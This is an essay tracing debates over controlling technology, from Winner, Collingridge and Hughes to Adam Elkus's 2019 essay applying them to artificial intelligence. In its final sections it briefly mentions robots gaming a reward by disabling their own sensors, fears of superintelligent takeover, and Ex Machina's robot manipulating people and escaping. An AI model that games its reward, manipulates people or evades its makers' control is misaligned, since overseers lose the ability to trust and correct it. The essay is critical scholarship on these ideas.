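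If Winner is right, citizens have much the same claim to decide on a major technical system as on a major law, and they need not wait for evidence that it injures anyone. A clean, safe and cheap system could still give a few people too much power over the rest.

The comparison has limits, because a legislature cannot undo a highway network as quickly as it can repeal a statute. This strengthens Winner's case for holding the debate early. But drift often prevents opponents from knowing in advance what a design will do, whereas they can read the text of a statute before the vote.

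Winner then lists the recommendations he might make if he were to end his book in the usual way. He would look for new kinds of technology to replace the oppressive ones, and would follow these principles:

- the people who will live with a technology should take part in planning, building and controlling it;
- non-experts should be able to understand its scale and structure immediately;
- it should be flexible, so that it does not fix people's lives in a rigid and irreversible pattern;
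- the more dependence it creates, the worse people should judge it to be;
- people should ask whether it is appropriate to the circumstances, as well as whether it is useful for some narrow purpose, and should be able to refuse it.

These principles can conflict. A computer is about as flexible as a machine can be, but few of its users can explain how it works. A household well is easy to understand and leaves a family independent of the city, but cities built central water supplies partly because shallow wells spread cholera. Winner does not explain how to choose in such cases.

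Winner also worries that he may not know enough about what he is proposing. Existing technologies already take up the space and resources that alternatives would need, and nobody has a body of knowledge about how to proceed differently. The counterculture of the late 1960s had hoped to change society by dropping out of it and raising people's consciousness. It changed clothes, music and language, and Winner notes that managers were soon wearing bell-bottoms and medallions, but the technical networks its members relied on did not change.

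### Unplugging a system to learn from it

Glenn Seaborg, a chemist who had led the American nuclear program, wrote that people could tear technology down and modify it "at will". Winner thinks this is almost pure fantasy, and doubts that Seaborg wanted anyone to tear anything down. But the remark gave Winner the idea that people might take a system apart for a while to find out what it was doing "for or to mankind".

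He calls this epistemological Luddism, epistemology being the study of knowledge. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. In Winner's account, they asked whether a new device improved the product and whether it improved the work, and wanted it forbidden if either answer was no. He admires these questions but does not propose smashing machines. In his version, participants disconnect a system, study what happens, and can reconnect it if they decide they want it back. They must not endanger anyone's life or safety.

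Winner wants participants to focus less on machinery than on how people depend on a device and arrange their behavior around it, what patterns technical methods impose on human relationships, and how large networks shape everyday life. In the simplest version, a group agrees to give up some device for a time. Winner expects its members to feel something like an addict's withdrawal, and he wants them to record every need, habit and discomfort as "prime data". Afterwards they discuss whether and how to use the device again.

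Winner does not say in the 1977 book how long this should last. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, in a response to Winner's prize lecture, quotes a 2020 interview in which Winner suggested a week or a month. Winner also said that he had often asked students to spend a week without a technology they depended on, write down what happened and discuss it in class.

Winner recommends television as a good subject, along with the car and the telephone. He does not work out an experiment, but his later remarks suggest what one might find. In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), he points out that nobody who developed television, and hardly anyone who bought a set, meant it to become the universal babysitter, yet this was one of its most common functions. Suppose that several families on a street agree to switch off their sets for a month. On the first evening, the parents find that they cannot cook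 dinner and amuse a bored four-year-old at the same time. They had thought of television as entertainment, and they learn that they were also using it for childcare. At the end of the month, they might go back to watching as before, use the television only in the hour before dinner, or take turns minding each other's children.

These families could not learn what a society without television would be like. Winner himself says that in a larger sense nobody can turn television off, because people talk about it at work and at school. A family without a set still lives among viewers and finds out how awkward that is. Similarly, people who go a month without a car in a distant suburb mostly learn that the shops are far away. People also need time to find substitutes, so a short trial will tend to make a technology look more necessary than it is.

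Winner's second version is for people who want to reform a factory, a school or a government agency. They would disconnect crucial links in the organization for a time and study the results. He expects chaos and confusion, but would rather have these in the open. Engineers now do something similar. The video company Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that shut down the company's servers at random during working hours, so that staff would discover weak points before a real breakdown. The method is evidently practical when the owner agrees and has spare equipment. Unlike Netflix, which was testing whether its service would keep running, Winner wanted people to ask what the service was for.

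His third version, which he considers by far the most significant, is to stop repairing systems as they break down. It is also the hardest to defend. He complains that cities keep building more freeways, suburbs, water supplies, power systems and sewers to keep a failing arrangement going, and suggests that it might be better to "let dying artifice die". This version has no agreed end date, and for some of his examples it breaks his own rule about safety. If a city let its sewers fail, an epidemic would probably break out before anyone came up with new ideas, and residents with money could leave first.

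Freeways are a better candidate. Lachney and Dotson (2018), in *Epistemological Luddism*, include cities that have dismantled urban highways among their modern cases of people rejecting a technology, along with "digital detoxes" and parents who take their children out of standardized tests. They add that some of these cases resemble Winner's idea more closely than others. San Francisco came close to it by accident. In 1986 its voters refused to demolish the Embarcadero Freeway, which ran along the waterfront. An earthquake closed the road in 1989, and the closure showed people that the city could manage without it, which the argument before the vote had not done. Officials decided to tear the freeway down instead of repairing it. Learning this from the closure was fairly safe, since drivers had other routes.

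### Sleepwalking into new ways of life

*The Whale and the Reactor* is a collection of essays, including "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", which became much more famous than the 1977 book. In the opening essay, Winner asks why people pay so little attention to what technology does to their lives. He blames the habit of treating the making of technology and its use as separate subjects. People leave the making to engineers, and use seems too simple to need any thought, because a person picks up a tool, does something with it and puts it down. As a result, nobody asks how a technology changes the activity it is used for.

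He calls the result technological somnambulism, or sleepwalking. He had already used the word in 1977, and he prefers it to determinism because people have real choices about technology. He is puzzled that they so willingly sleepwalk through changes in the basic conditions of their lives. They judge a device by whether it works, saves money or is convenient, and treat everything else as a side effect. He compares this to signing a series of contracts and reading the terms afterwards.

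Winner takes the phrase "forms of life" from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who used it to say that speaking a language is part of a wider activity, such as giving orders or telling stories. Winner applies it to technologies so woven into everyday activity that people can hardly imagine living without them. In his example, a man driving along a street sees his neighbor out walking and wants to invite him to dinner. He slows down, honks, and shouts through the window, but the startled neighbor can't make out what he is saying. Then another car honks from behind and the driver has to move on. Being in a car has made an ordinary invitation difficult, even though both men understand cars and neither has misused anything.

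People notice such patterns most easily when they first encounter them. A student once told Winner that his paper would be late because "it crashed this morning". Winner assumed the argument had collapsed, as some of his own had. The student meant that the computer holding the paper had stopped working, and Winner had to decide whether this was an acceptable excuse. He soon got used to computers crashing and stopped thinking about it.

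Winner objects to studying the "impact" of a technology after it has arrived, which he compares to measuring the tread marks once the bulldozer has rolled over us. He wants people to ask beforehand what kind of world they are making. He concedes that many innovations are too trivial to need this scrutiny.

The sleepwalking metaphor is more hopeful than most of the 1977 book, since a sleepwalker can wake up. It fits some of Winner's cases better than others. Parents who had drifted into using television as a babysitter could change their habits once they noticed, but the driver and the pedestrian could not talk across the traffic even if they were fully aware of their situation.

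### Letting citizens decide

The appropriate technology movement of the 1970s had already tried to put ideas like Winner's design principles into practice. It promoted small, ecologically sound devices such as windmills and solar collectors, and Winner thinks it failed mainly because its members believed that people would adopt better technology on their own. They expected people to see a working solar house and copy it until the country no longer needed nuclear power stations. They had no strategy for dealing with the companies and agencies that controlled energy, and they showed little interest in why earlier alternatives had lost. The devices also often did not work. Visitors to demonstration sites were commonly told that the windmill was under repair and that the solar collector should be running next week. Winner dates the movement's end to November 4, 1980, when Ronald Reagan won the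 presidency and the movement lost its audience in government.

So Winner proposed that citizens or their representatives examine the social arrangements that come with a major system before society adopts it. They would ask who gains and who loses power, and whether the result is compatible with equality, justice and the common good. He wanted new institutions in which experts and ordinary citizens would regularly meet face to face to debate these questions. If a technology could exist only in a form that conflicted with the society people had chosen, he thought they should exclude it.

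Winner thought the accepted grounds for objecting to a technology were far too narrow. Some colleagues studying electronic funds transfer had found that it could shift power from small banks to large ones and threaten people's privacy. When they asked him how to get policy makers to take notice, he advised them to show that it caused cancer in laboratory animals.

Arguments about efficiency also troubled Winner, even when they came from his own side. The energy analyst Amory Lovins warned that large, centralized energy systems led to technocracy and repression, and reported that the small-scale alternative was also cheaper. Winner asks whether Lovins would have given up the social advantages if small-scale energy had turned out to be more expensive. The question is fair, but Winner avoids the hardest form of it himself. In discussing solar power, he says he would not ask anyone to make "exorbitant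 economic sacrifices", without saying how large a sacrifice he would ask for.

Winner used solar electricity as his example of a choice that people could still make in time. A country could build big solar farms connected to the existing grid, put separate systems on the roofs of homes and schools, or build medium-sized plants for neighborhoods. Winner preferred a flexible pattern that gave more people responsibility for their electricity. He predicted that the industry would become centralized instead, because oil companies were buying up the small solar firms and government researchers were looking only for the most efficient design. He was partly wrong. Large solar farms are common, but about a third of Australian homes now have rooftop panels, mostly because of subsidies and falling prices, without the kind of public deliberation he had in mind.

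Public participation made much less progress. In his prize lecture, Winner recalls meetings at the Office of Technology Assessment, where experts sat at an inner rectangle of tables and observers, often from business, sat around them. The observers tolerated assessment as long as Congress did not interfere with companies' plans. Proposals to let ordinary citizens take part never got far. After the Republicans won Congress in 1994, they abolished the office, although Winner says it had never been especially consequential. Similar bodies survived in several European countries. Winner proposed reviving the American office with a citizens' council in each of the 435 congressional districts, perhaps with members chosen at random. A year later he wrote that his hopes seemed "more remote than ever".

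Even a successful council would face the problem of ignorance. Its members could question experts and learn much about one system, as jurors do about one crime, but they would rely on somebody to tell them which systems to examine. Their advice would also have little effect unless someone with authority had to act on it.

### Who could pull the plug?

An electricity company had built a nuclear power station at Diablo Canyon, near Winner's hometown of San Luis Obispo, California. It cost ten times the original estimate and stood next to what turned out to be an active earthquake fault. In a public lecture, Winner suggested that the community take over the plant before it started up and turn it into a park, where parents could picnic with their children and remember the time when people came to their senses. Nobody took this seriously. He thought too much money, too many careers and too much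 institutional momentum were already behind the plant.

Closing the plant would have been far easier then than later. In 2016 its owner agreed to shut it by 2025, and Gavin Newsom, then California's lieutenant governor, supported the plan. By 2022 Newsom was governor and the state was worried about blackouts. He pressed the legislature to keep the plant open for another five years, and it did. Dependence was not his only reason, because he also wanted to avoid burning more gas. Still, the case fits Winner's theory better than the space shuttle does, because Newsom had favored closing the plant but kept it open when the electricity supply seemed to need it.

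Winner's experiments would be hardest to carry out on systems like a city's power supply. A family can give up its television without asking anyone, but nobody can switch off a city's electricity for a month as an experiment, because patients on ventilators and people on the twentieth floor have not agreed to take part. A majority vote would not make it safe for them. A careful government could at most disconnect one part at a time, with warning and a backup, so it would learn less about life without the whole system.

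Nordmann suggests that the Covid-19 pandemic put people through a large-scale version of Winner's experiment. It taught many of them that they could work without commuting. But they did so by relying more on computer networks and home deliveries, so giving up one system made them more dependent on others. Nobody could have justified running such an experiment on purpose.

The 1977 book has a deeper difficulty. Winner writes that people who rely for their very existence on systems they do not understand or control are "not at liberty" to change them in any way. If this were strictly true, nobody could carry out his remedy on the systems that matter most. He seems to have seen the problem, because he admits that any attempt to reclaim control must at first appear "impractical and even absurd". Nordmann reads the proposal as a set of small occasions for waking people up, with no grand design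 behind it, which makes it easier to accept. People who can still give up a device for a week have some freedom left, and they may use it to notice what else they rely on. To stop relying on a power station, they would also need somebody to build another source of electricity before they switched the old one off.

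## Rival explanations and criticism of Winner (1980 to 1999)

Diablo Canyon was far easier to stop before it opened than afterwards. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British writer David Collingridge argued that technology in general becomes harder to control over time. When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify changing it. By the time they can see those effects, changing it has become slow and expensive.

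Collingridge and the American historian Thomas Hughes agreed with Winner that large systems are hard to steer, but they gave different reasons and so differed about when people should be able to intervene.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge's dilemma combines two of Winner's ideas, drift and the technological imperative. Drift begins because people don't know what a new technology will do. Changing the technology later is expensive because of everything they have built around it in the meantime. Collingridge called this condition entrenchment, and it is much like Winner's technological imperative after people have met all of the technology's requirements.

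Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience*, point out that Collingridge criticized the dilemma himself and looked for ways to keep technologies controllable. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe his advice to choose technologies that will be cheap to correct if the choice turns out to be wrong. He distrusted projects that take many years to build, come in very large units, tie up a lot of capital and need special infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, high-rise housing, irrigation schemes and the space shuttle.

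For example, a company that plans fifty small generators can stop after ten if people need less electricity than expected, while a company with one half-built reactor has to finish it or write it off. The small generators may produce more expensive power, and Collingridge accepted that flexibility could mean giving up economies of scale.

Collingridge also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Planners fear blackouts more than spare capacity, so they forecast demand generously and build enough to meet the forecast. Consumers get used to plentiful supply and use more, and the forecast then seems to have been right. Winner had told a similar story about power companies that advertised luxury appliances, but in Collingridge's version cautious planners can produce the same result by accident, without any advertising.

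The two accounts differ over how much an early warning should help. If ignorance is the main obstacle, a credible warning should lead to early control. Winner expects people to ignore many warnings because nobody has the job of acting on them. Leaded petrol supports Winner on this point, since workers were already dying in 1924, when hardly anything depended on the fuel. But Collingridge helps explain why nobody acted. Knowledge can arrive late because the person in charge of the research has an interest in the result. Robert Kehoe, who advised the company that sold the additive, dominated research on lead in the 1930s, and his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

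The end of leaded petrol favors Collingridge's explanation, because correcting the mistake cost little even though almost every car used the fuel. The number of people who rely on a technology is therefore a poor guide to how hard that technology is to change.

### Hughes and technological momentum

In *Networks of Power* (1983), Hughes compared how the United States, Germany and Britain adopted electricity. He treated a power system as made up of both people and equipment, and it could include banks and factories as well as generators. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), he thought that both social pressures and the limits of the science and materials affected how a system developed.

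Hughes held that society shapes a system while it is young, and that the system increasingly shapes society as it matures. American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve* recounts from his book that small-town councils in Victorian England stopped electrification for many years. An 1882 law had also discouraged investors by letting local authorities buy out private suppliers after 21 years. On the eve of the First World War, London still had dozens of separate suppliers with different voltages, while one company dominated Chicago. Much the same machinery was available in both cities, but their politics were very different.

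In *Momentum*, the American philosopher Andrew Feenberg explains how a growing system becomes harder to redirect. Its managers try to control its surroundings, as the managers of Galbraith's firms do. Early technical choices shape the habits of the organization, which stops exploring alternatives, and changing direction becomes very expensive. There can also be good engineering reasons to expand. Offices use most of their electricity during the day and homes use more in the evening, so a company that serves both can keep its generators busy for longer.

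Hughes had used the idea of momentum in a 1969 article about the German chemical industry. BASF had learned to make ammonia under very high pressure, and after the First World War it was looking for new uses for its engineers and equipment. It turned to methanol and then, as part of the IG Farben group, to making petrol from coal. The petrol cost too much to compete with ordinary fuel, and in 1933 the group signed an agreement with the Nazi government that guaranteed a price for it. This closely resembles Winner's pattern of organizations looking for a new mission, although the directors could have refused to sign.

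Winner and Hughes largely agree about mature systems, and Winner also wrote of their momentum in 1980. They disagree about young systems. Winner's imperative applies from the first day, because a generator is useless without wires and customers. Hughes expects a young system to take different forms in different places, depending on who has political power there. London fit his view for a time, but in 1926 Parliament created a board to connect the country's power stations, and within a decade Britain had a national grid. The councils had more effect on when electricity arrived than on what kind of system the country ended up with.

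Hughes considered technology quite tamable and rejected the picture of it as a juggernaut that drags society along. Momentum is a matter of degree, and a strong enough outside force, such as a war or an oil crisis, can change a system's course. But people usually judge a system's momentum after the event, by how well it resisted reform. To predict whether a system will resist, they would have to measure its momentum beforehand, perhaps by the capital and careers that depend on the present arrangement.

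### Designs that settle disputes

Winner refined his position in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), which separates two ways a technology can be political. The first is through a design that settles a dispute. For example, in the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II added new molding machines to his reaper factory in Chicago, at an estimated cost of $500,000. The machines made worse castings than the old process, at a higher cost, and the company abandoned them after three years. But unskilled men could run them, so McCormick could get rid of the skilled workers who had organized a union.

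McCormick could have bought different equipment, and the molders would have chosen differently had they been in charge. With technologies like this, the question about control is who took part in the choice. Winner adds that people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology. Afterwards equipment, investment and habit fix the choice, and the original flexibility "vanishes for all practical purposes". This point is half of Collingridge's dilemma, which dates from the same year.

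Winner then describes technologies that seem to require a particular kind of authority, however people design them. His clearest case is the atom bomb. Any government that owns one has to keep it under a strict chain of command, whether the country is a democracy or a dictatorship. People can control such a technology only by deciding whether to have it.

Winner distinguishes technologies that require a certain kind of society from those that only suit one. Many supporters of solar energy thought it suited a decentralized society, but they did not claim it made one necessary. Winner also distinguishes authority inside a technical system from authority in the country around it. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, had argued that cotton mills and railways would need obedient workers even after a revolution. That argument does not settle how people should govern the country.

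The same distinction leaves room for choice inside a system. Somebody has to decide which train goes first, but it doesn't follow that the shareholders must appoint that person. The business historian Alfred Chandler thought that railroads and similar industries needed large managerial hierarchies, while others pointed to worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia. Winner does not try to settle this. He complains that people seldom discuss the question, because others dismiss appeals to liberty or equality as "no way to run a railroad".

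Winner also feared that strict authority would spread beyond the nuclear industry. If power stations ran on recycled plutonium, governments might spy on workers and ordinary citizens to prevent theft, and might override the courts if anyone stole some. France has used recycled plutonium in its reactors since 1987, under heavy guard, and still has independent courts and free elections. So a country can apparently confine much of this authority to the industry, although France has not faced the major theft he had in mind.

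### The low bridges of Long Island

The most famous example in Winner's essay concerns Robert Moses, who built roads, bridges and parks around New York from the 1920s to the 1970s. About two hundred low overpasses cross his parkways on Long Island, some with only nine feet of clearance at the curb, and the buses of the time were twelve feet tall. Winner took the explanation from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, in which Caro wrote that Moses built the bridges low on purpose to keep poor people, who traveled by bus, away from his public park at Jones Beach. In Winner's version, Moses was also keeping out black people. Moses had also vetoed a railroad extension to the beach.

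The German sociologist Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, showed that scholars had changed details of the story as they retold it. He also doubted the original account. Caro's evidence for the motive came from interviews, decades after the event, with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and Lee Koppelman, a regional planner. Koppelman had noticed how low the bridges looked and measured one at eleven feet, but he had only inferred the reason.

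Joerges gave a more mundane explanation for the low bridges. American parkways were scenic roads for private cars, and the authorities banned buses and trucks from them, so Moses had little reason to pay for higher bridges. The bridges also did not cut anyone off from the beaches, because ordinary roads led there too.

But a ban on buses does not clear Moses. According to Caro, Shapiro said that Moses expected later politicians to let the buses in, and built low because a law is easier to change than a bridge. Joerges himself mentions that the bus lobby won an exception on one parkway, from Washington to Mount Vernon. In 2017 the historian Thomas Campanella found that the bridges on one of Moses's Long Island parkways were lower on average than those on similar roads nearby. That counts against Joerges's claim that Moses did nothing unusual, but it doesn't show why he built them low.

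Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, objected to the search for a true version of the bridge story. In passages Joerges quotes, they called the story an urban legend and "essentially inconcludeable", and denied that anyone had definitively established what Moses intended. They also regarded artifacts as ambivalent, so that technology "does and does not have politics". Joerges answered in *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999) that he had never offered a definitive version. He wanted teachers to handle such neat parables with care, and he disputed Winner's general claim as well as the example. He thought a bridge's power comes from the rights and rules people attach to it, and hardly ever from its shape.

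Woolgar and Cooper may well be right that nobody will ever be sure of Moses's motive, but a twelve-foot bus will hit an eleven-foot bridge however people describe it. Joerges is right that the ban kept the buses out, but a legislature could have lifted the ban quickly, and the bridges would still have been there. So the bridges could restrict people who had no part in the decision, even if Moses meant no harm by them.

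If the story about Moses's motive is false, Winner loses his most memorable case of deliberate exclusion. He still has McCormick's machines, which Joerges overlooks when he calls the bridges Winner's only immediately plausible case of this kind. Winner also says designs can exclude people unintentionally. Buses, sidewalks and buildings kept many disabled people out of public life, mostly because of long neglect.

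His fullest example of this sort is a tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. It cut harvesting costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large growers. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Two researchers who studied the case found that the machine's developers did not want to concentrate the industry.

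The harvester is a better example of lost control than the bridges are. If Caro was right, Moses controlled his bridges, and people objected to Moses himself. Engineers built the harvester to solve a practical problem and growers bought it to save money, but nobody seems to have planned the result. Winner adds that research at public universities had favored large farms for decades. A group of farmworkers sued the university for spending taxes on such projects, so they evidently thought someone was in control.

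### The people who choose

Social constructivists hold that social groups shape a technology as they contend over it. They object that talk of autonomous technology hides these groups by treating the outcome of a dispute between people as a property of machines. Melman had made a similar complaint about the Pentagon, but he looked for a few decision-makers at the top, whereas constructivists look for every group with a stake in the design and don't assume that any of them is in control.

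Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, used the bicycle as their main example. The typical bicycle of the 1870s had a huge front wheel. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and took nerve to ride, while many women and older men considered it dangerous. Because the groups saw the same object differently, they wanted different improvements. Air-filled tires were introduced to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at them until riders who used them started to win. The argument then died down, and a low bicycle with air tires came to seem the obvious design. Someone who studied only the modern bicycle might think this outcome had been inevitable.

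The history of the bicycle is good evidence against the idea that technology follows a single path, but weaker evidence against Winner, who thought that people choose at every step. The objection does apply to his habit of describing "the system" as the actor when particular executives made the decisions.

The habit can also be convenient for those executives, because an executive who calls a new technology inevitable doesn't have to defend the decision to build it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that even if technology does not drive history, influential people's belief that it does has real consequences.

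### Winner's reply

Winner answered the constructivists in an address at the closing session of a 1991 conference in Puerto Rico. Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, remembered the address as "somewhat provocative". Winner published the argument in 1993 as "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty", which Elkus later used. A black box is a device that people use without looking inside, and the constructivists had proposed to open it and show how the contents got there. Winner thought they had done this carefully but had left out most of what made technology worth studying.

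Winner complained that constructivists explained where technologies came from and then lost interest. A complete history of the arguments among cyclists would not explain how bicycles later affected women's freedom to travel. Winner is plainly right, as a matter of logic, that explaining a technology's origins does not explain its effects, and his account of drift depends on the same point. But the later effects also involved choices, including those of the women who took up cycling, and a constructivist could study those choices in the same way.

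Winner also asked who decides which groups are relevant. If researchers look for the people who took part in a dispute over a design, they will miss the people who never got a say. The tomato harvester put many farmworkers out of work, but they might hardly appear in a history of how engineers designed it. Some political scientists had made the same mistake earlier. They studied only open conflicts and concluded that many groups shared power, and their critics replied that powerful people can keep an issue from coming up at all.

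Other scholars have found similar gaps. Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, conclude that constructivists have done little to show how social structures influence technology. Genus and Stirling make a related criticism of Collingridge, who wanted the people affected by a technology to have more influence over it but did not explain how to identify those people or how they would gain that influence.

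Winner also argued that if every group's view of a technology is as good as any other's, a researcher has no basis for judging whether the technology is good or bad. He thought this led to moral and political indifference. He accused the constructivists of ignoring deeper patterns that might push many different groups in the same direction, including what people call autonomous technology.

Winner's own theory depends most on that last complaint, but the argument about excluded groups does not support it. That argument shows that some people have much less control than others, which Melman would gladly have accepted. To defend the idea of autonomous technology, Winner would have to show that even the most influential groups could not have chosen very differently.

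### Feenberg and democratic redesign

In *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, Brey contrasts Winner, who attacked constructivism, with Feenberg, who borrowed from it. In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg says he combines an older philosophical concern about technological civilization as a whole with close study of particular designs and disputes. He accepts that engineers can usually make a thing work in several ways, and that social interests help decide which one they choose. He also agrees with Winner that the choice tends to favor people who already have power. He concludes that everyone else can press for a different design, even after a system is in use.

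One of his examples is the steamboat boiler. Boilers on American steamboats often exploded in the early nineteenth century, and owners resisted paying for safer ones. Congress imposed stricter standards in 1852, and engineers eventually took it for granted that a boiler should meet them. Another example is Minitel, a small terminal that the French telephone service gave to households in the 1980s to look up information. Users turned it into a way to message strangers, which its planners had not intended, and the service adapted.

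These cases count against Winner's claim that flexibility vanishes once people have made their first commitments. So does one of his own examples. He reports that designers were already rebuilding many things to suit disabled people, who had campaigned for the changes. People can often add a ramp even to a building, which is about as fixed as a technology can be.

Each of these changes, however, left the larger system in place. French users changed what Minitel was for but did not decide whether the country should have a national network. Feenberg himself says in *Momentum* that Americans cannot practically return to cities built around buses and trolleys. He therefore urges developing countries, especially China, to study the mistakes of richer ones before committing themselves.

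China is an interesting test because it had the early knowledge that Collingridge thought people usually lack, and its government had great power over industry. It has since built the world's largest high-speed rail network and become the world's largest car market. The government had promoted carmaking as a pillar of the economy from the 1990s, so officials chose at least part of the dependence on cars that followed.

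## Adam Elkus applies Winner to artificial intelligence (2019)

Adam Elkus took up Winner's objections to the constructivists in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, a long essay he posted on his website in October 2019. He came to the subject from military affairs. He had been a cybersecurity fellow at the think tank New America, whose undated biography, *Adam Elkus*, lists a master's degree in security studies, a column for the site War on the Rocks and doctoral work at George Mason University on computer models of how adversaries make decisions. Much of the essay concerns opponents who adapt to each other, perhaps because of this background.

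Elkus begins with the familiar demands that people stay "in the loop" when machines act, or that engineers "align" AI with human values. He then asks what it would mean for people to control a technology at all. He describes four ways of understanding the problem and admits that he prefers some to others.

### Getting what one asked for

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics in the 1940s, noticed that some new machines were harder to predict than old ones. A thermostat has a feedback loop, which compares the temperature of a room with a setting and corrects the difference automatically. A system with many such loops may do things that even its trained operators don't expect. Similarly, a programmer can write every instruction in a program and still not know everything it will do when it runs.

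In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener asked whether a creator could lose a game to his own creature, as God might lose to the Devil in the Book of Job. Game-playing programs suggested to him that a creator could. Elkus reduces the argument to three conditions:

- all the legal moves in the game are knowable;
- an unambiguous standard scores each move as better or worse;
- the player can adjust its moves to score higher.

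Checkers meets all three. A program that plays thousands of games and keeps whatever raises its score can learn to beat the person who wrote it without needing a mind or any ill will, even though all its ability comes from that person's design.

A programmer who loses at checkers to his own program has not yet lost control of it, since he wanted it to play well. Trouble begins when the score doesn't match what the maker wanted done. Elkus mentions robots that were rewarded for finishing a job and earned the reward without finishing it, by disabling their own sensors so that they detected no more work to do. Wiener liked to compare such cases to Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to do his chores, can't make it stop, and ends up with two brooms when he chops it in half.

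The obvious remedy seems to be for engineers to specify more carefully what they want, work out what could go wrong and limit the damage if it does. Elkus observes that each generation since the 1940s has rediscovered Wiener's problem and proposed much the same remedy. He says nobody can discount the warning. His only complaint is that the fables are told from the point of view of whoever cast the spell and mostly leave out the other people in the house.

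### Jessica's laptop

Jessica is one of those other people. The security writer known as SwiftOnSecurity invented her as a teenager who lives with her mother in a small apartment and doesn't know whether they can pay next month's rent. Her laptop is an old hand-me-down. She can't afford antivirus software, and she has neither the time nor the interest to find a free program and learn how to set it up. After a series of things go wrong, the laptop is secretly recording her through its camera, microphone and keyboard. Elkus says she represents many real women whom men have spied on, stalked or murdered.

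Perhaps nobody meant to fail Jessica. Elkus explains that computer security developed in the armed forces and other large organizations, where experts pictured a foreign intelligence service attacking a headquarters and designed protection for customers with money and trained staff. On this second view, people control a technology when it meets the needs of everyone it affects, so Jessica lacks control even though no machine has escaped its designer's control.

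This makes control political, because people's needs conflict. The police may want phones they can search, while Jessica may want a phone that nobody can search. Elkus cites the planning scholars Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who in 1973 called such problems "wicked", meaning that nobody can state them definitively or find an objectively correct solution. The usual proposals are to bring social scientists into technical work, teach engineers about social questions and give the affected communities a say in the design.

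Elkus thinks this approach "falls apart upon sustained examination", mainly because, as Winner had argued, a technology's origins don't explain its effects. The computer owed a great deal to the military, yet hippies took it up too. Elkus uses the Moses bridges as a warning, though he considers Robert Caro's story more thoroughly discredited than it is. He adds that social influences probably matter most while a design is still changing, and that the effects of a mature technology are only loosely related to the people and practices behind it. This is close to what Hughes said about momentum.

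Jessica's case fits this argument badly. Elkus explains her trouble by the origins of computer security, which is the kind of explanation he then tells readers to distrust. Her trouble is also fairly easy to reduce. Many computers now install security updates and run antivirus software by default, so someone in her position has some protection without needing to understand it. Before those defaults could exist, somebody had to think of people like her as customers, as the social view recommends.

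### The monster that nobody can stop

Elkus traces the fear of superintelligent machines to Wiener, Alan Turing and Turing's colleague, the mathematician I. J. Good. Turing and Good predicted that machines would one day quickly become much more intelligent, and might then dominate or exterminate humanity. Elkus sees "more than an uncomfortable grain of truth" in this. The abilities that let people do good also let them do evil, and he expects the same of machines that can do what people do.

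Elkus objects to how later writers have imagined the machine. He thinks they follow the rules of horror stories, in which people can't understand the monster, but it understands them easily and adapts to whatever they try. In the film *Predator 2*, for example, government agents wear suits that hide their body heat from an alien hunter. The alien adjusts its sensors until it finds a signal they forgot to hide, and kills them.

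Elkus points out that anyone who accepts these rules has described something nobody can stop. He then finds it rather disappointing to hear that the answer is to "spend a lot of money researching math problems". He compares the resulting debates to people fighting their own shadows on the side of a tent.

The argument holds for a perfect adversary, but most security work assumes an imperfect one. Elkus, whose own field is security, says that every security system has some loophole that an adversary with enough resources could exploit, yet banks still lock their vaults. Research on controlling machines can likewise be worthwhile if it prevents some failures or makes them easier to notice, even if it could never stop a perfect adversary.

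Elkus also makes fun of Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from the internet forum LessWrong in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it. Some readers were so upset that several message boards banned mentioning it. The episode shows that clever people can frighten themselves with abstract reasoning, but it has little bearing on whether a machine could get out of control. Elkus adds that the usual assumptions about superintelligence are "incoherent and circular", which would be a much stronger objection if he explained why.

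### A different ending for Ex Machina

Elkus then suggests that people who fear superintelligence may lack imagination. Perhaps the terrible force has already won, and people have not noticed because they were expecting a monster. He finds this possibility in *Autonomous Technology* and explains it through the film *Ex Machina*.

In the film, a technology executive named Nathan Bateman invites a programmer, Caleb Smith, to his isolated house to judge whether a robot called Ava is conscious. Smith falls in love with her and decides to help her escape. Bateman has planned this as a test of her ability to manipulate people, but he underestimates them both. Ava kills Bateman with another robot's help, locks Smith in a room and takes his place on the helicopter.

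So far this is Wiener's contest, in which the maker loses to the creature. Elkus imagines a different ending, in which Ava keeps her promise and runs away with Smith, but only because a human companion helps her pass as human. She gradually isolates him from his friends and family until he depends on her completely. He excuses whatever she does and can't imagine life without her, but in the end he might wish she had left him to die.

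Elkus compares the relationship between people and technology in Winner's theory to an abusive relationship. Such a relationship begins with two people who believe they can meet each other's needs. The terms slowly change to the disadvantage of one of them, who becomes less and less able to recognize this or to leave. People likewise take up technologies to improve their lives and end up "hopelessly dependent" on them, without any meaningful control. Elkus calls this the darkest version of the control problem. Wiener's followers can at least try to write better specifications, and the social critics can include more people in decisions, but Elkus suspects that nobody can define Winner's problem well enough to prevent it or repair it afterwards.

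Elkus's everyday example is faulty software. All programs have bugs, and users work around them for so long that they forget the bugs were mistakes. He says the user then has to do what the software requires.

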